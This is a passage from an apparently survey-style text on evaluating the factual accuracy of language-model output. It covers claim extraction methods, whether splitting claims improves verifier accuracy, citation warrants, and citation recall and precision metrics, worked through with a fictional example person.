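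VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The model skips advice, opinions and fiction. The model's input includes up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims and needs no separate rewriting step.

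Three annotators compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. This result exaggerates VeriScore's advantage, because the annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues, to save time and money, had switched off the SAFE step meant to remove such content. In a second, more convincing test, VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories, where there is hardly anything to check.

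The method is slow, however. Song and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to extract the claims from 400 answers. *VeriFastScore* (2025) keeps their definition of a verifiable claim and tries to speed up the rest of the method.

### Claimify: leaving ambiguous sentences alone

VeriScore assumes that the surrounding text always makes a sentence's meaning clear, but sometimes it doesn't. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a system from Microsoft Research, Claimify, that can decline to split a sentence. It has four stages:

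1. A program divides the answer into sentences and attaches some surrounding text to each.
2. A language model removes whatever nobody could verify. In an example from Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about the system, a sentence describes how John and Jane's partnership illustrates the importance of collaboration. Only the existence of the partnership survives.
3. The model looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning after seeing the context, the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and goes no further with it.
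4. The model splits what remains into claims, and puts words that it has inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets are a small but useful idea, because they show a reviewer which words the original sentence didn't contain.

In stage three, Claimify drops the whole sentence even if part of it is clear. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences with the three models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried. In a 200-sentence report, that would be about five to eleven sentences. A person could easily read that many, but they go unchecked if the system doesn't show them to anyone.

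### Five ways to split a sentence badly

Researchers' lists of requirements for a good split differ somewhat, but most can be reduced to five: the claims should be faithful to the text, complete, self-contained, verifiable and not redundant. *CREDENCE* (2026), for instance, separately requires every person, place or organisation in the sentence to appear in some claim. Suppose a model writes of Mara Lind, "She took her PhD at Uppsala in 1998 and boldly moved to Toronto in 2001." Each split below breaks one of the five requirements.

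| Requirement | Bad split | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Mara Lind took her PhD at Uppsala in 1999." | The text gives 1998 |
| Complete | "Mara Lind took her PhD at Uppsala in 1998," and nothing else | The move is missing |
| Self-contained | "She moved to Toronto in 2001." | Nobody can tell who "she" is |
| Verifiable | "Mara Lind's move to Toronto was bold." | This is an opinion |
| Not redundant | "Mara Lind moved to Toronto in 2001." "In 2001, Toronto became Mara Lind's new home." | One fact counts twice |

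The unfaithful split is the most dangerous one here, because 1999 is the right year. Huang (2025) warns about this in *DecMetrics*, using a false birth date for Lanny Flaherty as an example. If the splitting model knows the true date and writes that instead, the claim passes and the text gets a high score despite its error. A model that knows more could make such silent corrections more often. A check on faithfulness would have to compare the claim with the original text as well as with the source.

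Incomplete splits are also hard to notice. A claim that the split leaves out is never checked, so it can't be flagged as unsupported, and a reviewer who sees only the flags has no reason to look for it.

The main problem with redundant claims is that they distort the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that few such museums are better, and that this holds worldwide. A text can therefore score several points for one uncontroversial fact.

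### How small should a claim be?

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This obviously contains one claim for each state, but one could split it further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity out of their evaluation.

The choice of split changes the score even though the sentence is equally wrong each time. The source on Lind confirms a PhD from Uppsala but dates it to 1999, and it doesn't mention Toronto. If the extractor makes one claim about the PhD and one about the move, the source supports neither, and precision is 0. If it makes four claims (she has a PhD, it is from Uppsala, she took it in 1998, she moved to Toronto in 2001), precision is 50%. Adding "Uppsala is a place" and "Toronto is a place" raises it to 67%, if the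 checker accepts such trivial claims.

Errors are easier to locate in small claims. If only "she took it in 1998" fails, the reviewer knows where to look. Small claims also seem easier to judge consistently. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two language models agreed on 89 to 92% of verdicts about claims but only 82 to 85% of verdicts about whole sentences.

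But small claims lose context, so Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit. They propose "molecular" facts, which can stand alone but carry as little extra information as possible.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France's population, as of 2026 and excluding the overseas departments, is 64.5 million. The claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" is atomic, but a source that includes the overseas departments will contradict it. Keeping every detail in one claim avoids this, but then one wrong detail makes the entire claim fail.

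Their solution is to extract a core triple and attach the details as separate qualifiers. Lind's degree would become

$$
\big((\text{Mara Lind},\ \text{took PhD at},\ \text{Uppsala}),\ \{(\text{year},\ 1998)\}\big).
$$

The program searches for the triple and its qualifiers together and asks the verifier which part is wrong. The triple and each qualifier count as separate units, so this fact would score one out of two. A triple with its qualifiers closely resembles a record from a fixed-field check, except that the model creates the fields during extraction.

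On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues annotated, this score differed from the human score by 0.082 on average. The difference was 0.092 when Liu, Thoma and Rettinger made the same system pass or fail each fact as a whole. The gain is modest, and the comparison probably favours small units because the human scores were counts of atomic facts.

### When a rewrite changes the claim

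Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Replacing "she" with "Mara Lind" is easy, but it is harder to recognise when a detail that looks optional needs to be kept. Microsoft's post gives the example of a sentence about how the World Trade Organization has made exceptions to its open-market philosophy by supporting trade barriers when member countries break their obligations. An extractor might reduce this to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". The original sentence implies this claim, which is understandable on its own, but a checker would find plenty of evidence that the organisation works to reduce barriers and would probably call the claim false.

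Adding context to a claim can introduce errors, because the added words weren't in the original sentence. If an extractor changes "Mara Lind" to "the Canadian chemist Mara Lind" when the text doesn't give her nationality, the claim may fail because of the extractor's mistake, or the search may turn up another woman of the same name. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise Gunjal and Durrett's method for this risk, because it relies on the model's prior knowledge of a person instead of on the text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger read VeriScore's claims and found that it sometimes adds information with no basis in the text.

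People also find it hard to say how much context is enough. Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context changes the verdict. For an extracted claim $c$, a model writes $c_{\max}$, a version with all the context that the text provides. The system searches for evidence on each version separately, obtaining $E_c$ and $E_{\max}$. It then checks whether $E_c$ supports $c$ and whether $E_{\max}$ supports $c_{\max}$.

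If the verdicts differ, the missing context mattered, unless $E_c$ supports both versions, in which case the shorter claim led to better evidence. If both versions pass, the system also checks whether $E_c$ supports $c_{\max}$, which catches claims that pass for the wrong reason. For example, an extractor might turn a sentence calling Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies into "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named John Miller would support that claim, but the page has nothing to do with the original sentence.

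The test is good at allowing omissions that don't make a claim ambiguous. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped to secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but only one court fits the description.

### How well do extractors do?

The best results come from plain encyclopedic text. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They judged 409 of the claims faithful to the answer and 397 understandable on their own, and found three claims missing.

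In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on 25 model answers, which gave them 429 sentences to annotate. Three of the researchers labelled the splits without knowing which method had produced them. The splits from FActScore's prompt were about as complete as the best of the others, but they scored close to zero on uniqueness because nearly every sentence produced overlapping claims. Each extra claim requires another search and another verdict, and across six test sets FActScore generated 22.9 claims per input on average, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore and 8.1 for the model the researchers had trained themselves.

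All three annotators agreed on 93% of the uniqueness labels but only 74% of the faithfulness labels. Deciding whether a claim keeps the meaning of its sentence takes much more judgment than seeing that two claims repeat each other, so the figure of 409 out of 410 may partly reflect how simple those texts were.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the broadest comparison, on 396 long answers by Microsoft's Copilot to questions of many kinds. To measure completeness, they broke each sentence into elements and marked each as verifiable or not. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the 50 stars and the 13 stripes, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". An extractor that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" finds a factual claim but misses both verifiable elements. The table includes DnD, a method that splits text into claims and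 decontextualises them in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims | Follow from the text | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

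VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, but it misses 44% of the checkable content. SAFE and DnD capture far more of it, but they also include most of the opinions. Claimify strikes the best balance, largely because of its second stage. Without that stage, its overall score for capturing the right elements falls from 83.7 to 54.4 out of 100.

Claimify's developers designed these tests, and GPT-4o did both the extracting and the judging. The developers checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the labels for whether a claim covered an element. The ranking seems believable, but the remaining gaps matter more for oversight. Even Claimify missed about one verifiable element in eight, and a perfect verifier could not check elements that were never extracted. About a fifth of each method's claims failed the context test, and for Claimify the verdict changed in 11.5% of cases. Some of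 those changes may have occurred because the two searches returned different pages, not because of the missing words.

An extractor's output also depends on the details of its prompt. *CREDENCE* reports that prompt differences alone had created gaps of up to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the systems it compares.

### Why results on biographies may not carry over

Bouchard and colleagues found three missing claims compared with 410 extracted ones, while Claimify missed about 12% of verifiable elements. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the kind of text probably explains part of the gap. A biography consists largely of statements that a person did something somewhere in some year, and these are easy to split into separate claims.

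Liu, Thoma and Rettinger measured the effect by running the same extractors on biographies and on LongFact, a set of answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. A language model judged whether each extracted claim followed from the text. The share of claims that did fell from 99.5% on biographies to 92.9% on LongFact for RefChecker, which extracts bare triples, from 99.6% to 97.0% for VeriScore, and from 99.6% to 98.5% for their own method. The three methods scored almost the same on biographies, so a test on biographies alone would not have revealed RefChecker's weakness.

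Explanations and arguments have longer claims than biographies do. Song and colleagues compared 200 claims from FActScore's biographies with 200 from answers that explain something to a layperson, and found an average length of 7 words in the biographies and 12 in the explanations. Often the extra words can't be removed without losing meaning. One of their examples is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. An extractor could split this into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation, and both could pass without any check on whether the victory solidified the reputation, which is the point of the sentence.

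Technical and legal reports depend on such links, expressed by words like "because", "despite" and "therefore". These reports also violate Min and colleagues' assumptions. Experts may dispute whether a source supports a causal claim, and an error in the main conclusion matters more than an error in a date, though factual precision counts them equally. A recommendation may not count as a claim at all. Microsoft's post treats the statement that emerging markets need comprehensive strategies as an opinion that an extractor should leave out. This is correct for fact-checking, but the recommendation may be the part of a report that someone acts on.

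Low scores on such texts are also hard to interpret, because VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the evidence is inconclusive. Three people compared 320 of its claims, from a wide range of texts, with Google results and found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. For example, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the results didn't show whether the claim was wrong.

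Better tests would need human labels for individual facts in argumentative and technical writing. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger point out that few such datasets exist because they are expensive to make. Their own main test of scoring again used the 2023 biographies.

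## Does splitting a claim make the verdict more accurate?

Even a complete and faithful split doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. In experiments that compared splitting a claim with judging it whole, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of almost 26 percentage points to a loss of almost 28. The effect depends largely on how well the verifier can already judge the whole claim, and on whether anything recombines the parts afterwards.

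### What splitting can gain and lose

The argument for splitting is that correct text can obscure an isolated error when a verifier judges a response as a single unit, as Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) argue in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. *CREDENCE* gives an example from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Two versions of a claim state that a gene variant increases the production of one protein and alters another. They differ only in whether the variant delays or causes the degeneration of certain neurons. A verifier accepted both versions when it read each one whole. After splitting, it accepted every part of the right version and rejected the part about the neurons in the wrong one.

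Magomere and colleagues found the same problem when they reviewed their own system's errors. Their splitting model had left some multipart claims whole, and the verifier had then accepted those claims based on evidence for only some of the parts.

Splitting a claim can also make the verdict less accurate, because the parts lose the context of the whole claim and any mistakes in the split add to the verifier's own. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where the verifier judged the whole claim correctly but went wrong after a split, and found familiar faults in the splits, such as missing details, vague references and redundant fragments.

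Such faults don't always matter much. *VetScore* (2026) describes a system that checks answers to veterinary questions. Its developers read 120 splits and found faults in 11, most of them minor. When they corrected those 11 by hand and ran the check again, the scores for the 11 moved by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

### If every part must pass

Most checkers that need one verdict on a whole claim use the all-parts rule, under which a claim stands only if every part does. Let $v(c_i)$ be 1 if the verifier finds that the source supports part $c_i$, and 0 otherwise. The verdict on the claim is then

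$$
V(c)=\min_i v(c_i).
$$

Rejecting a claim when any of its parts is rejected is logically sound, because a statement that joins several assertions is false if any of them is false. But the verifier makes mistakes, and these accumulate across parts. If it judges each part correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it accepts a true claim of $n$ parts with probability $0.95^n$, which is about 74% for six parts.

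If a false claim has exactly one wrong part, the verifier accepts the claim only if it misses the error and passes the other $n-1$ parts, which has probability $0.05\times 0.95^{n-1}$.

| Parts | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 96.1% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 96.8% | 78.4% |

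So the rule makes a checker stricter as claims get longer. The checker misses slightly fewer errors but raises many more false alarms. In a report with 200 true sentences of six parts each, it would wrongly flag about 53 for a reviewer.

The last column also gives a break-even point, assuming half of the claims are true. If a verifier would judge more than 85% of six-part claims correctly when reading them whole, splitting makes it less accurate, even though it judges 95% of the parts correctly.

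If the verifier's errors on the parts of a claim are independent, it accepts 74% of true six-part claims. If the errors cluster, as they do when it has found the wrong Mara Lind, it accepts more, somewhere between 74% and 95%.

Some designers soften the rule. Hu and colleagues have the verifier give each part a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and they accept the claim if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5:

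$$
H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}
$$

They chose the harmonic mean, $H$, over the lowest score because a single verifier error can ruin the lowest score. However, $H$ brings back some of the problem that splitting was meant to solve, because high-scoring parts can hide a bad one. If one part scores 0.2 and every other part scores 0.95, a claim with two parts has an $H$ of 0.33 and fails, but a claim with six parts has an $H$ of 0.58 and passes.

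Oukelmoun and colleagues take the opposite approach. For each part, they take the strongest support anywhere in the source and subtract the strongest contradiction. If the result is zero or less for any part, their system flags the entire response, because in an audit one false statement may be enough to invalidate a document. Which rule is better depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm.

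### Stronger verifiers gain less

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether splitting helps. They combined three splitting methods with verifiers of different strength and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives their results on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, for two compact models that judge whether a text supports a claim. (WiCE's creators also devised one of the splitting methods.)

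| Splitting method | Parts per claim | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Without splitting, the verifier AlignScore was barely better than guessing, and two of the three splitting methods improved it slightly. MiniCheck was much better without splitting, and all three methods made it worse. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller parts are easier to judge, which helps a weak verifier most, but each extra part adds another chance of a bad split or a bad search result.

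The pattern had exceptions. On longer ChatGPT answers, the score of the strongest verifier, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with splits from VeriScore but fell to 57.9% with splits from FActScore, which produced many more parts. The score recovered to 67.0% when the researchers had a model find the faults in FActScore's splits and revise them. The drop with FActScore came mostly from bad splits, which better splitting models may make less common.

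*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the compact model in the table, reports a similar test under the all-parts rule. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. With two to four parts per claim, it also made checking two to four times as expensive. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

Two studies of numerical claims reached opposite conclusions about splitting. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that it raised F1 by 31.6% for entailment models, which classify whether a text supports a statement. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions made language models that reason before answering perform worse. Some sub-questions concerned side issues, and the models' reasoning drifted towards them. Sampling several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim, which left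 little for splitting to add. The studies differ in more than the verifier, but their results fit the explanation that splitting mainly makes up for a verifier's weak reading comprehension.

### Each part needs its own evidence

A verifier also needs the right passage for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators then read news articles from around the time of each event and marked the sentences that settled each part.

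In one condition, the model (Qwen3-14B) received every part of the claim next to the evidence sentences for that part. In another, it received every part followed by all the evidence for the whole claim. Splitting improved the verdicts significantly only in the first condition. In the second, it didn't help and often made the verdicts worse, and this also happened on two other datasets.

The best results are an upper limit, because the model also received the annotators' verdict on each part. When a model supplied those verdicts instead, an "unverified" verdict on a part did much less damage to the final answer than a confident wrong one. This is another reason for a checker to have a separate "not found" result.

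In this experiment, people selected the evidence by hand, which is the work an automatic check is supposed to save. An automatic checker has to search for evidence on each part of a claim separately, and a part that has lost its context makes a poor search query.

### CREDENCE and the claims that gained most

*CREDENCE* reports the largest gains from splitting. It splits claims with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and judges them with a version of the same model trained to recognise support and contradiction. It uses five public test sets to compare whole claims, its own splits and splits made with FActScore's instructions.

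| Test set | Whole claim | CREDENCE splits | FActScore-style splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

Splitting hardly changed the result on FEVER, a large set based on Wikipedia, probably because its claims are short and often state only one fact. The big gains came on political statements (LIAR-PLUS) and scientific claims (SciFact). With the same verifier, FActScore-style splits lost 9 points on FEVER and 20 on CovidFact. This may be partly because they lose details. One split dropped the number from "1,000 years", and another turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of what they believed.

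Much of the 25.8-point gain on SciFact probably didn't come from exposing hidden errors. The gain corresponds to about 48 of the 188 claims in the test, but only about 23 (12%) join two or more assertions with a conjunction. A stricter way of combining verdicts would by itself raise the score, because 124 of the claims are false. A program that always answered "false" would score 66%, compared with 54.1% for whole claims.

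It is also unclear how the verdicts were combined, because the paper describes the rule in two ways. In one passage the majority of the parts decides, and in another a single refuted part is enough to reject the whole claim. The difference matters for the example about neurons, because two of the three parts of the wrong version pass, so a majority vote would accept it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

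An accuracy score doesn't show whether the verifier had good grounds for its verdict. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tests whether the text a verifier cites in favour of a claim, called the "warrant", establishes that claim.

They began with a form of splitting that resembles a fixed schema:

1. A model sorts the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and ignores any slot that the claim doesn't use.
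2. For each slot and each document, it copies out a passage that supports or contradicts that slot.
3. A program accepts the claim if the passages cover the slots and no contradiction outweighs them.

Their repaired version, SIFT, adds a step in which the model looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the claim as a whole. If it finds one, the program changes the verdict to match.

Dey and Collomosse compared both versions with direct prompting, where a model gives a verdict and a quotation in one step. They tested three small open models, with 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters, on four test sets. Filling slots without the repair lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, from 88.7% to 61.1%, and SIFT raised accuracy back to 78.7%. Across those ten combinations, re-scoring against the full claim recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy.

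Splitting hurt accuracy most on short claims. For example, when a program splits "Mara Lind studied at Uppsala" and puts "studied" in its own slot, the verifier has to decide whether a document supports "studied", which isn't really a claim.

To measure the quality of the warrants, they use the Warranted Supports Proportion:

$$
\text{WSP}=\frac{\text{accepted claims whose cited text entails the full claim}}{\text{all accepted claims}}
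$$

A separate entailment model decides whether the text entails the claim. With direct prompting, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 67.4% of one set of claims with retrieved evidence, but its WSP was only 29.7%, so when it accepted a claim, the text it cited usually didn't establish that claim. A checker could get a high WSP by accepting almost no claims, so WSP means little unless accuracy is reported too.

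The measure seems fairly reliable when human annotators have already picked out the relevant sentence. In those cases, 97.8% of the acceptances it approved were correct by the human labels, though it failed to approve about a fifth of the correct acceptances. Nobody has compared it with human labels on the sets where a checker has to combine several documents.

### How a citation fails

Dey and Collomosse sort bad warrants into four main types, plus a label for quotations that are empty or cannot be found. The examples here apply them to the claim that Lind received her PhD from Uppsala in 1998.

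| Failure | Problem with the cited text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It concerns the wrong person, object or event | A page about another Mara Lind |
| Predicate | It has the right person but the wrong property, action, quantity or time | "Lind received a licentiate from Uppsala in 1998" |
| Aggregation | It covers each part separately but not the combination | "PhD" from one entry and "1998" from another |
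| Undercutter | It supports the claim until one reads the context | A page that gives 1998 and corrects it to 1999 further down |

Splitting a claim can cause an aggregation failure, in which every part is true but the whole claim is false. A checker that looks for "PhD", "Uppsala" and "1998" separately finds all three in the source on Lind. Writing the parts as full sentences doesn't necessarily help. "Mara Lind has a PhD", "Mara Lind took a degree at Uppsala" and "Mara Lind took a degree in 1998" are all true, so the all-parts rule accepts the claim. But the claim is false, because her 1998 degree was a licentiate. No verifier, however accurate, could catch this from the parts alone, because none of them states that the PhD dates from 1998.

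A later check can correct some of these errors. Dey and Collomosse added a simple program that compares SIFT's verdict with a separate search of the documents for support and contradiction, and can overturn the verdict. It reduced aggregation errors, but identity and predicate errors persisted. The program only adjusts verdicts, so it can't supply a passage about the right Mara Lind if the extractor never picked one out.

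(An undercutter needs text that the checker may never have retrieved. It is a different problem from a text whose parts are all true and correctly combined but which still misleads.)

The large losses came from rigid slots, not from splitting in general. When Dey and Collomosse used free-form atomic claims instead, accuracy fell by at most 7.4 points compared with direct prompting. It rose in six of the twelve combinations and fell in the other six, so splitting did not consistently improve accuracy on these models.

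WSP, however, was higher with splitting in all twelve. On Gemma 2 9B and FEVER, it rose from 49.7% to 68.1%. This matters for oversight because a reviewer confirming an accepted claim will read the cited text, which is more useful if it establishes the claim. The comparison may favour splitting somewhat, since a direct answer comes with one quotation while a system that splits can join several.

All these models were small, and larger ones may benefit less. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the program that overturns verdicts made little difference to accuracy, though it still improved WSP on all four test sets.

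### Do verifiers check every part anyway?

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models check each part of a claim without being told to, and its results suggest that they often don't. Such checking was one possible reason why strong models might lose little or nothing when they judge a claim whole.

Most existing tests can't distinguish a verifier that checks a whole claim from one that checks only its most prominent element. Test designers usually make a false claim by changing that element, for instance by swapping a number or reversing a trend, so both verifiers will reject it.

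Liu and colleagues therefore used GPT-5-mini to write "compositionally infeasible" claims, in which the most prominent part is right and the error is elsewhere. The model starts with a true claim and its source and builds a graph of five facts read directly from the source, three statements about how those facts relate, and three conclusions. It then makes one of those statements or conclusions false, leaves the facts alone, and writes a false claim to match. One of the researchers read all 685 results and kept 583, discarding those that were ambiguous or accidentally true.

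In one example, a chart shows a system beating a baseline by about 0.15 at one noise level. The false claim is that the system keeps a similar lead across most noise levels. The lead is real at that one level, but a reader has to look at the rest of the chart to see that the claim is wrong.

The researchers tested eight commercial models on clinical trial reports, scientific tables, and charts from computer science papers. All eight did worse on the new false claims than on ordinary ones, for all three kinds of source. The drops were often largest on the charts, which come from the SciVer benchmark.

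| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Compositional false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

GPT-5.4 rejected 44% of the true claims, which may help explain why it looks much more careful than Gemini 3.0 Flash here. A model that rejects nearly everything will catch most false claims without checking them closely. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for the Claude models' good results.

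They then tested whether explicit splitting would help, using only Gemini 3.0 Flash. Some prompts told the model to accept a claim only if the source supported every part, while more lenient prompts told it to reject a claim only if the source contradicted it. Each kind had a plain version and a version that made the model list the claim's parts first.

Listing the parts strengthened the effect of whichever rule the model was given. With the lenient rule, the model accepted more claims, both true and false, than under any other prompt, and with the strict rule it accepted the fewest. When the researchers plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, all the prompts lay along a single curve. Splitting therefore changed how strict the model was without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. This result is also expected from the arithmetic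 of the all-parts rule if the verdicts on the parts are no better than the verdict on the whole.

Another experiment suggests why. Giving the models the individual facts from the graph didn't consistently improve accuracy, but adding the statements about how the facts relate did help. On the trials and tables, the complete graph brought accuracy close to the maximum, though it nearly gives the answer away. The result for the individual facts is more informative, because it means that the models mainly had trouble combining facts rather than finding them, and splitting a claim into separate facts doesn't help with that.

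Some claims in the test don't need this kind of reasoning, though. In one example from the clinical trials, the source limits eligibility to Japanese women, but the false claim is that women of any background can enrol. A single line refutes it, so a checker that properly tested each part should catch the error. The overall scores therefore don't separate two weaknesses, overlooking a part and failing to combine several parts.

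OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models have since succeeded the models in the table and may well make fewer of these mistakes. Within the open Qwen3 family, larger models did better, but models of every size rejected a smaller share of compositional false claims than of ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 73.4% of compositional ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter version on compositional claims mostly made it reject more claims of every kind.

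### When to split

Splitting is most likely to help when a claim is long, the verifier is unreliable on the claim as a whole, and a reader could check each part separately against its own passage. A sentence that lists someone's degree, employer and prizes is a good candidate. Splitting gains nothing for a short claim with one fact, and it can lose the main point of a claim about a cause, a comparison or a trend. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that a fixed way of splitting may work poorly when claims vary widely in how many facts they contain. A checker should therefore decide for each claim whether to split it, and how finely.

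The strongest reason to split a claim may be that verdicts on the parts show a reviewer where to look. This can save a lot of time even if the overall verdict is no more accurate.

A sensible approach is to keep the parts for this purpose and also have the verifier judge the full claim against the source, much as SIFT does. This adds only one verdict per claim. When the two methods disagree, the sentence should go to a person. If all the parts of the sentence about Lind's degree pass but the full claim fails, the reviewer knows to check how the parts fit together, and will find the two degrees.

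## How well do citations and automatic verifiers hold up in benchmarks?

An attribution benchmark is a collection of claims, each with a source and a human label recording whether the source supports the claim. Researchers can use it to test a verifier by counting how often the verifier's verdicts match the labels. They can also use it to test how well a model cites sources, by having the model answer questions with citations and judging whether the cited sources support the answers. These new answers have no human labels, so in most such tests a verifier judges them, and its mistakes affect the model's score.

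Verifiers do fairly well on short, plain passages and much worse on technical ones. Research agents' citations usually look better than they are.

### What counts as support

Many of these benchmarks are based on the definition of attribution in Google Research's Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a sentence $s$ as attributable to a source $P$ if a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Annotators first decide whether the sentence makes sense in context, then whether the source supports it.

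The definition allows some reasoning. If a source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 at the time, even without mentioning his age. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes is harder to judge. A source that gives the running times of the three films supports it only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the cinema versions. Readers with different knowledge can therefore disagree about what a source supports.

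AIS leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, an automatic test for models that write with citations. A model answers 3,000 questions, citing 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web, and a verifier decides whether the cited passages support each sentence.

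Let $C_i$ be the set of passages cited for sentence $s_i$, and let $\phi(X,s)$ be 1 if the verifier finds that the passages $X$, read together, support $s$, and 0 otherwise. The citation recall of the sentence is

$$
r_i=\begin{cases}\phi(C_i,s_i) & \text{if } C_i \text{ is not empty}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

and the citation recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision scores each citation separately. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

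$$
\phi(\{c\},s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C_i\setminus\{c\},s_i)=1.
$$

A citation scores 1 if $r_i=1$ and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average score over all its citations.

Suppose a model has three passages for an answer about Mara Lind. Passage U, the Uppsala source, dates her PhD to 1999. Passage T, a staff directory, records her move to Toronto in 2001. Passage H, a history of the Uppsala chemistry department, doesn't mention her.

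| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Lind took her PhD at Uppsala in 1999. | U, H | 1 | U 1, H 0 |
| Mara Lind moved to Toronto in 2001. | U | 0 | U 0 |
| Mara Lind moved to Toronto two years after her PhD. | U, T | 1 | U 1, T 1 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The second sentence is true but cites the wrong passage. Citing T instead would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80%. Neither passage alone supports the third sentence, so the verifier has to read them together.

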